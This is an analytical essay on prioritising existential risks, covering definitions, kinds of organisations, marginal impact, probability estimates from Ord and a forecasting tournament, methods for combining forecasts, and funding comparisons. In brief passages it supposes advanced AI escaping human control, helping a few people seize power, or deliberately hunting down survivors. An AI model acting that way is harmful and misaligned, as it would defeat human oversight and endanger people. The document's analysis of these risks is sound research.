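# How to prioritise among existential risks, and how organisations working on them can coordinate

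## What existential risks are and who works on them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity can become. Possible sources include nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Charitable funders, universities, governments and companies put money and staff into lowering these risks, but none has enough to do everything. They have to choose which risks to work on, how to reduce them, and how to coordinate their work with others.

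The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A stolen car is personal and "endurable". A genocide is local and "terminal", because it destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild, or a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

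Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser category that includes every existential risk, though most global catastrophes would not be existential. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term for any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, but not one that kills 10,000 people, and they deliberately leave the range in between vague. The Global Challenges Foundation uses a much higher threshold of 10% of the world's population, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.

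The Black Death shows the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), a research note accompanying the book *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that the plague killed about 10% of all people then alive, and cites another estimate of 5–15%. In Europe it killed between a quarter and a half of the population. The population there recovered within about two centuries, according to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, though this is a video script and not the strongest source. The plague was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure and close to the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold for one, but it was not an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered.

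*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if you count only the people alive at the time, but enormously worse if you also count all the generations that would otherwise have followed. Much of the case for treating existential risks as a separate category therefore depends on a moral view about future people that not everyone shares.

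The word "permanently" makes the definition hard to apply, because when a disaster strikes people can only forecast whether its effects will be permanent. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by an Oxford policy research group, points out that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so there is no record of how civilisation copes with anything worse. The Black Death is encouraging evidence about losses of around a tenth, but little evidence about losses of nine tenths. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the label should depend on how things turn out in the end or on how much value or potential humanity stood to lose, given the probabilities at the time. If a collapse left the survivors a one in ten chance of rebuilding and they succeeded, it would not count as an existential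 catastrophe on the first reading, but arguably would on the second.

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, so a permanent tyranny would fall outside it. 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Project use broader definitions, close to Bostrom's. Two organisations can therefore both say they work on existential risk but mean different sets of outcomes.

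### The main risks

Most discussion of existential risk concerns six dangers. A 2022 US law names five of them and covers the sixth, AI, under "emerging technologies". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US government, covers all six.

- Advanced AI could escape human control or help a few people seize lasting power, and it could also make several of the other dangers on this list worse.
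- Engineered pandemics worry researchers more than natural ones as a cause of extinction, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly usually spreads less, and a designer might get around that limit.
- Nuclear war could lift so much smoke into the atmosphere that harvests fail; one model of an exchange of 4,000 weapons has temperatures falling by about 8°C and food production stopping for four to five years.
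- Extreme climate change means warming far beyond the likeliest range, perhaps 11–12°C, at which most of the planet would become uninhabitable.
- Asteroids and comets could end human life if one of sufficient size hit the Earth, which in Bostrom's estimate means a body at least 1 km across and probably 3–10 km.
- Supervolcanoes could chill the climate by throwing sulphur gases into the upper atmosphere, and Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption.

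The likelihood of each of these risks is disputed, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Geologists can count the craters that asteroids have left, but Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for AI risk.

The risks also differ in who can reduce them. One powerful country might deflect an asteroid on its own, as the Global Priorities Project notes, while preventing nuclear war needs the cooperation of most or all states. For all of these risks, safety is what economists call a public good, meaning that everybody benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. A country that spends money on it bears the full cost but receives a fraction of the benefit, so countries tend to spend too little. Similarly, Coefficient Giving (2025), a large philanthropic funder, argues that firms in AI and biotechnology collect the rewards of new capabilities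 immediately, while the risks are distant and fall mostly on other people. Future generations may have the most to lose, but they cannot influence governments or companies by voting or buying.

### Kinds of organisation

Funders decide which of the other organisations can exist and how fast they grow. They can also move money between risks far more quickly than a virologist can retrain as an arms control expert. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which received early support from Coefficient Giving, advises other large donors. But funders depend on the rest of the field for information, and they can only fund work that someone is willing and able to do.

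Academic centres can spend years on a question that has no client and no deadline. They also train people, and their work goes through peer review, which gives it credibility with officials and other scientists. The concept of existential risk came out of academic philosophy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge continues to operate, but the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded and directed, closed in 2024. Its closure shows that such centres rely on their host universities as well as their donors.

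Technical research groups build and test things. METR, a non-profit, measures what the most advanced AI models can do without human help. Blueprint Biosecurity works on physical defences against pandemics, such as better protective equipment. These groups can hire engineers and change direction faster than most university departments, and they have no product whose launch depends on a reassuring result. However, they usually lack the power to make anyone act on their findings.

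Policy institutes turn research into options for officials and have the contacts to present them. RAND, an American research institute, has a division for global and emerging risks that includes a Center on AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). RAND also operates a federally funded research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, which produced the assessment by Willis and colleagues. This role gives RAND's analysts an audience that university researchers would struggle to find, but it probably also limits how bluntly they can criticise the government that commissions the work.

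Campaign groups are under no such restraint, so they can make a danger publicly controversial and press politicians who would prefer to ignore it. Extinction Rebellion does this for climate change, and PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The drawback is that a campaign works best with a simple demand, and its supporters may not follow if it changes focus because the evidence has shifted towards a different risk.

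Only governments can pass laws, levy taxes, sign treaties and decide what happens to nuclear arsenals. An American law of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior officials from across the government, including the State Department and NASA. Congress asked for a report within a year and another every ten years, which is slow for any risk that depends on fast-moving technology. Britain has a more specialised body, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. No government has a systematic effort to understand global catastrophic risk as a whole, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*. The article treats the American law as a blueprint for one part of such an effort.

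Safety teams inside AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can study a model before its release, change how the company trains it and argue internally for a delay. An outside group may not find a fault that an inside team could have caught earlier until the public has the model. But a safety team answers to an employer that competes for customers and can overrule the team or close it.

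These kinds of organisation complement one another. A funder might pay a technical group to develop a method for making AI systems safer, which a company team would then need to apply to a real model. If the method is expensive, a government may need to require it of every company, so that the careful ones do not lose business to the rest. Extra money for one of these steps does little if another is missing.

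### Marginal effect and counterfactual impact

People deciding where to put resources often use two ideas from economics. The marginal effect of a contribution is what the next unit of money or labour achieves, rather than the average achieved per unit so far. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the contribution and what would have happened without it.

A hypothetical group tests wastewater from aircraft for unfamiliar pathogens. It has spent $10 million to cover the ten busiest airports, which handle half of all arriving passengers, so each million dollars has added an average of 5 percentage points of coverage. The eleventh airport is smaller, and spending another $1 million there would add only 1 point. A donor deciding today should judge the group by that 1 point, because the first ten airports are already covered. Suppose a second group, which tests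 wastewater from ships, has averaged only 2 points per million but would also add 2 with its next million. The donor's money would do more good there, even though the second group's average is lower.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the health ministry would pay for the eleventh airport if the donor did not. In seven cases out of ten, passengers there get the same protection either way. The donor's expected counterfactual impact on coverage is

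1 − (0.7 × 1) = 0.3 points,

plus whatever good the ministry does with the million dollars it has saved. That last term is easy to forget. If the ministry spends the money on something just as useful, the gift has done about as much good as it first appeared to do, only somewhere else. If the ministry spends it on something useless, the gift has achieved less than a third of that.

The same reasoning applies to labour. If a researcher takes a job that an almost equally good candidate would have filled, the researcher adds the small difference in how well the two would do it, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

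Adding up the counterfactual impacts of groups that work side by side can count the same result more than once. Suppose the eleventh airport needs both the donor's money and the ministry's permission, and no one else can provide either. The point of coverage would be lost without the donor or without the ministry, so each can truthfully claim the whole point, although only one point was gained. An organisation that adds up the impact reports of everyone in its field may therefore conclude that the field has achieved far more than it has.

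### The decision problem

The money and staff for reducing existential risks are divided among many separate actors, and each answers to somebody different, whether a donor, a university, an electorate or a board of investors. If one person controlled all of these resources, the task would be hard but familiar. They would compare what the next dollar or worker would do in each place and send it where it would do the most. The actual actors share the aim of preventing a catastrophe, but few of them have only that aim. Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing.

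They also disagree about facts. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change will do great damage but is unlikely to end civilisation, and it ranks the dangers of advanced AI first. Many climate campaigners fear that climate change will end civilisation. Part of this dispute is about which scenarios to consider. 80,000 Hours argues mainly from those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the worst of which involve about 6°C of warming. The Global Priorities Project gives more attention to the small chance of warming well above that and to the conflicts that might follow, so the two organisations can accept the same climate science and still have different priorities.

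Better evidence might in time settle some of that, but not disagreements about values. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe people survive depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who may never be born. A funder who gives them little weight has good reason to prepare for an ordinary severe pandemic, while one who gives them full weight will look for whatever could kill everyone, even if it is far less likely. A strategy essay from Coefficient Giving uses its own labels, "Level 1" for events that kill hundreds of millions and "Level 2" for human extinction, because people use the standard terms in different ways.

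The actors also need to keep talking after they divide up the risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn that people who study one risk at a time tend to fix on whichever danger has captured the public's or the experts' imagination, and may back a precaution against it that makes another danger worse. Even if two funders agree on every fact and value, when neither knows the other's plans, both may pay for the same laboratory, or each may leave it to the other and it closes.

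## How likely each catastrophe is and how far the estimates can be trusted

A funder choosing between asteroid defence and pandemic defence needs some idea of how likely each catastrophe is. The past helps us estimate the natural risks. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, that humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the total natural risk is below 1 in 2,000 per century.

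There is no long historical record from which to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years, or from an AI system able to overpower humanity, which nobody has built. Probabilities for these dangers are therefore judgements, and people's judgements can differ by a factor of many thousands.

### Ord's estimates

Ord gave his best guesses for the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets together at 1 in a million. His total for all causes was about 1 in 6.

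Toby Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He said their purpose was to show the right order of magnitude. Read that way, they support ranking AI above nuclear war, where the gap is a factor of 100, but do not clearly support ranking it above engineered pandemics, where the gap is a factor of three.

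In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers because the old ones were rough and he thought none had changed much. He did say that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction of change in the risks from pandemics or AI.

Estimates of climate risk fell for two reasons. Countries were on course to emit less than the worst scenarios assumed, which reduced the danger itself. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming seem less likely, but the danger had been smaller all along. A funder therefore can't conclude from a lower estimate alone that anyone's work made the world safer.

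Nuclear risk rose because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also stopped funding it. Ord weighed the development of Covid vaccines within a year against weak spending on preparing for the next pandemic. On AI, he was somewhat reassured that the leading systems were language models, which learn from human writing, rather than the game-playing agents he had worried about in 2020. But he expected people to turn language models into agents, as they since have, and he thought competition between the largest technology companies was increasing the risk. In a later interview for The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still put the total existential risk at roughly 1 in 6.

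### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were "superforecasters", who have excellent records in short-term forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The rest were experts from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, treats the results as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, though not necessarily correct.

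Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either experts or superforecasters, and later argued with members of the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they asked each participant to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast for dates after 2030, and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about 2100.

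In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's estimates, which cover the period to 2120 and also include permanent collapses that some people survive.

| Danger | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
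|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The ranking of the risks depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog commentary, suggests the reason is that an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss a few isolated groups.

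Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 12% and of extinction at 3%, the latter about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. For all causes together, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives expert medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The expert groups were small, with about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts. The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in separate surveys. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, too few for a very meaningful median.

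Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the groups converged very little over months of argument and millions of words. The groups disagreed most about AI. Sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would take a lot of resources and that an AI would have little reason to do it. More worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might only need to succeed once.

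The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' median from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

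Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the risk of extinction from AI, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This could be a reason to trust the lower figures, but that top fifth contained only five people. The superforecasters' better scores came mainly from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts.

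The AI forecasts are also old. Participants last updated them on 31 October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. In February 2026, 59 people who had attended the same event agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. These figures do not show a rise from the tournament's 1% or 6%, because the question was broader and the respondents were a self-selected group.

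The tournament's two groups agreed more about how to divide money than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear war first in only one case, when the post-tournament survey asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. They may have thought that AI was a smaller problem than nuclear war but more underfunded.

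### Why estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of 600,000

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, has published a far lower estimate of the risk of human extinction from nuclear war than either group. His estimate is about 6 in a trillion (5.93 × 10⁻¹²) in a typical year between 2025 and 2050. The superforecasters' median of 0.01% by 2050 is equivalent to about 3.6 in a million per year, roughly 600,000 times Grilo's estimate.

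Grilo began by multiplying three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 1.31% is the chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, which he derived from forecasts on the website Metaculus. The 4.22% is the chance that world food production then falls below what humanity needs. He found it by simulating a million wars with different numbers of detonations, shares of weapons aimed at cities and amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere. The one in a million is the chance that humanity dies out after such a shortage.

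He then took the geometric mean of this result and a much lower estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he had drawn from the death tolls of past wars. This mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, was his final figure.

Grilo's one in a million chance of extinction after a global food shortage matters most. Even if nuclear war and a food shortage were certain every year, the product of his three probabilities would be 1 in a million, still below the superforecasters' figure. If his other two probabilities stayed the same, the chance of extinction after a food shortage would have to be about 0.65%, or 6,500 times his figure, to match theirs. The remaining factor of 93 comes from combining the product with the record of past wars.

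It is also the weakest step. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction in an average year. The calculation should instead use the chance of extinction after a nuclear war and a global famine. If a famine leaves humanity with only the normal risk for a mammal, nuclear war would seem to add nothing to the risk. Grilo replies that people now produce so much food that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of a typical mammal species. He also cites a guess by Luke Oman, a co-author of research on nuclear winter, that the chance of extinction is 0.001–0.01% after a war that produces more soot than Grilo's threshold for a global food shortage. Using the top of that range would raise the product to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, still only about 1/65 of the superforecasters' annual figure.

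The food calculation is uncertain too. Grilo used two estimates of the soot produced per kiloton of explosive power, and they differ by a factor of almost 70. He also assumed that people would adapt as successfully as if they shared the world's food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the edible crops now fed to livestock.

Such a low estimate also leaves almost no room for the model to be wrong. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is at least 0.001%. Then the funder's overall estimate must be at least

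0.1 × 0.001% = 0.0001%,

or 1 in a million, however small the risk may be in the other 90% of cases. Grilo accepts this way of averaging but still expects an extremely low answer. He thinks people tend to pick probabilities between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand, which can greatly inflate estimates for very rare ones. Several tournament teams also wrote that some people would almost certainly survive on islands or in caves. These are good reasons to doubt the superforecasters' figure, but they do not establish one as low as 6 in a trillion. Grilo's estimate also covers only extinction, while a war that wrecked several great powers could raise other existential risks, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny.

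A similar gap exists for asteroids and comets, where the evidence is much better. Ord puts the risk per century at 1 in a million, while a calculation that Grilo prefers gives 2.2 in a trillion. The lower figure counts only comets more than 100 km across, on the grounds that some people could survive the impact of a 10 km object. Much of the disagreement is about what humanity could survive, which cannot be determined by counting craters.

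### Combining forecasts

A funder who does not know whom to believe can combine the estimates, but the method of combining them can change the ranking. Suppose one forecaster puts danger A at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is

(10% + 0.1%) / 2 = 5.05%,

while the geometric mean is

√(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%.

If both forecasters put danger B at 2%, both means for B are 2%. Danger A then ranks above B under the arithmetic mean but below it under the geometric mean.

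The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right model and the funder thinks each is equally likely to be that person. By the rules of probability, the funder's own probability is then 5.05%. If only one of extinction from AI and extinction from a pandemic can happen, the arithmetic mean forecasts for the two also sum to the mean forecast for either, which is generally not true of geometric means.

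The geometric mean suits estimates that are noisy measurements of the same quantity, if each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Its defenders often apply it to odds instead of probabilities, which here gives about 1.04%. If new evidence leads both forecasters to double their odds, the combined odds double too, so the funder gets the same result whether they combine the forecasts before or after the evidence arrives.

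The highest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, and very low ones can greatly lower a geometric mean. If the second forecaster in the example changed 0.1% to one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to about 0.00003%. The arithmetic mean of Grilo's two inputs would have been about 47 times his final figure. Combining that final figure with the superforecasters' gives about 1.8 in a million per year with the arithmetic mean and 4.6 in a billion with the geometric mean. Since the main doubt is whether Grilo's model is right, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. The tournament's organisers avoided both means by reporting medians, which don't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

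### Whose definitions and whose numbers

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the definition of existential risk depends on a contested view of what makes a future good. In his later work, Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Two people who agree on every prediction about the future could therefore give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

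Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then reflect on that question. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to this potential without some idea of what it consists of. They would separate the study of extinction and mass death, which people with very different values want to avoid, from the ethics of which futures are worth pursuing.

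Critics also worry about who makes the estimates. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of its money. People with similar backgrounds may make similar mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Cremer and Kemp add that a number can make a guess seem scientific, and that the media repeatedly mistake Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe for the chance of extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* makes the same mistake.

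The tournament avoids some of these problems. It defined its outcomes by numbers of people, and about half of its participants were generalists rather than specialists in the risks. But the superforecasters are a narrow group, and the wider public did not take part.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that any choice between risks implies probabilities. Suppose a grant could cut either the risk of extinction from a pandemic by 1% or the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 5%, both in relative terms. A funder who cares only about preventing extinction and chooses to reduce the pandemic risk is acting as if it were more than five times as large as the nuclear risk. Critics can challenge that assumption more easily if the funder writes it down.

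This is a good answer to anyone who wants to avoid probabilities altogether, but the choice implies only a rough ratio, not a figure like 0.38%. It also leaves open whose values should define the outcome. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. They want analysts to state their assumptions openly and a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking. They also suggest a minimum standard of plausibility, so that highly improbable dangers do not absorb the field's attention, but applying that standard would still require judging how likely each danger is.

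## Where an extra dollar or worker reduces the most risk

A funder needs more than a probability for each catastrophe to decide where to give, because the biggest risk may already have plenty of money, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Funders and career advisers therefore often judge a problem by its importance or scale (how much good solving it would do), its tractability or solvability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already gets).

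Coefficient Giving devised this framework. 80,000 Hours then worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to turn it into a formula, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
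- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal effect. The "% of the problem solved" and the "% increase in resources" cancel out. The calculation also works for an extra year of somebody's labour.

Take a danger with a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so that solving 1% of the problem removes 0.02 percentage points of risk. If raising resources by 1% would solve 0.05% of the problem, and the field spends $100 million a year, then an extra $1 million removes

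0.02 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.001 percentage points,

or 1 in 100,000. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the framework, notes that the multiplication holds however results depend on spending. It is true by definition, so a funder learns nothing from it until they fill in the numbers.

80,000 Hours scores them in points, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it does not believe the differences are that large. A very high score may contain a mistake, and work on a problem that looks unimportant today may turn out to be unexpectedly useful.

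### Logarithmic returns

Most fields do their easiest work first, so extra money achieves less as spending grows. A common way to model this is to assume that every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Call the risk r, the annual spending S, and the fraction of the risk that a doubling would remove d. Raising spending from S to S + x then removes

r · d · log₂((S + x)/S),

and for a small increase the reduction per extra dollar is

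r · d / (S · ln 2),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The risk r stands for importance, d for tractability and 1/S for neglectedness.

Here is an example with invented figures. Danger A has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the world spends $500 million a year on reducing it. Danger B has a 0.1% chance and gets $30 million. For both, doubling the spending would remove 1% of the risk. An extra $1 million a year then removes

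For A, the result is 0.05 × 0.01 / (500 × 0.693), or about 1.44 in a million. For B, it is 0.001 × 0.01 / (30 × 0.693), or about 0.48 in a million.

Danger A is 50 times as large as danger B, but an extra dollar does only about 3 times as much good there because A already receives about 17 times as much money. This threefold difference is about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale. The calculation assumes that doubling the effort would remove 1% of either danger. If it would remove 4% of B, an extra dollar would do more good there.

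The case for this model comes mainly from Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who asked what to expect from work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose a problem will cost somewhere between $10 million and $10 billion to solve, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Doubling spending from $100 million to $200 million then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does doubling it from $1 billion to $2 billion, which takes ten times as much extra money.

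Those are the chances before work begins. If the field has spent $1 billion without success, the total cost of a solution must lie between $1 billion and $10 billion, and doubling spending to $2 billion has about a 30% chance of finding one. A long record of failure is therefore not always a reason to stop, though the calculation assumes that the problem can be solved and that doing so would cost no more than $10 billion.

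Returns are also roughly logarithmic in a field of many separate problems if their difficulties vary widely and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Cotton-Barratt reasons that each tenfold step in difficulty then holds about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much effort to work through. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling the total effort halves the value of an extra unit. In one of his simulations, where people worked on 100 equally valuable problems at once, that value fell by a factor of only 1.4 when the total doubled.

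The total number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that it may have other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where returns fall more slowly. None of this evidence concerns existential risks, and several of the fields that work on them are young.

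Coefficient Giving also assumes logarithmic returns to its grantmaking by default, according to the essay *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. For GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on global health, it has assumed that returns diminish more slowly. Doubling the money then lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

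### How much goes to each risk

Spending on AI safety is growing so fast that figures go out of date within months. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic funders, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400 million because it adds up the grants listed under two of Coefficient's funds. It projects that the next largest donors in 2026 will be Longview Philanthropy, with $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, with $250 million. Both projections are rough. The Longview figure, for example, comes from doubling the growth in a running total during the first half of the year.

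Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025. In April 2026, the funder said in a message published in *Open Thread 428* on the blog Astral Codex Ten that it expected to direct more than $100 million that year, and the total has since passed $150 million. Other counts of biosecurity spending are much larger because they include more kinds of work.

| Risk | Amount | What the count includes |
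|---|---|---|
| AI | About $550m in 2025; almost $1.8bn expected in 2026 | All funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, with some gifts counted twice; no spending by governments or AI companies |
| Pandemics | Over $150m in part of 2026 | Coefficient Giving alone |
| Pandemics | About $1bn a year | All philanthropy for preventing pandemics, in 80,000 Hours' estimate |
| Pandemics | Probably under $10bn a year | All spending aimed at worst-case pandemics, in 80,000 Hours' estimate |
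| Climate change | $6–10bn in 2024 | Philanthropy only |
| Climate change | About $1.6tn a year | All finance for climate projects worldwide |

The biggest recent change in funding for nuclear risk work is the MacArthur Foundation's departure. The foundation provided about 45% of spending, so if nobody replaced that money, spending fell to about 55% of its old level. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times, as much good as before. This calculation doesn't account for experienced people leaving the field, which may make an extra dollar less useful because there are fewer of them to hire.

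The choice of which spending to count can reverse a ranking. Ord's estimates make AI three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics. If the two are equally tractable, and AI safety receives the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, the comparison depends on how much is already spent on pandemics. Counting only Coefficient Giving's $150 million, an extra dollar does about four times as much good there as in AI safety. With the $1 billion from all philanthropists, it does 1.7 times as much good in AI safety as in pandemics, and with $10 billion, 17 times as much.

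The narrow count of pandemic spending is too low, because Coefficient is not the only funder, but the $1 billion figure includes too much. Only a small fraction of it goes to preventing pathogens that could threaten humanity as a whole, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' guide to that career. On these figures, an extra dollar would reduce AI risk roughly as much as pandemic risk. The superforecasters' medians would favour AI, by a factor of about three even on the narrowest count of pandemic spending.

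The $1.6 trillion spent on climate change pays mainly for work that would be worth doing even if warming had no chance of ending civilisation, but every tonne of carbon dioxide this work avoids also makes extreme warming less likely. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct" effort, by people deliberately working on a problem, and allows for the rest by giving the problem a lower score for tractability. This is reasonable, but it means that a low spending figure alone does not show that a problem is neglected. The spending must also match the risk, so a funder can't compare the small chance that climate change ends civilisation with all the money spent on preventing floods and droughts.

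Total AI safety funding in the table grows by a factor of about 3.2 between 2025 and 2026, which lowers the value of giving an extra dollar to the field. How much lower depends on the model of returns. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as in 2025. If they follow the square-root pattern of young fields, it would do about 56% as much.

### Objections to the framework

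Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, objects that people have not defined tractability usefully. If it means how much of a problem a given sum would solve, a funder can multiply it by importance and ignore neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' definition avoids making neglectedness redundant, but a funder who can fill in all three of its ratios already knows what an extra million dollars would do, and might have estimated that directly.

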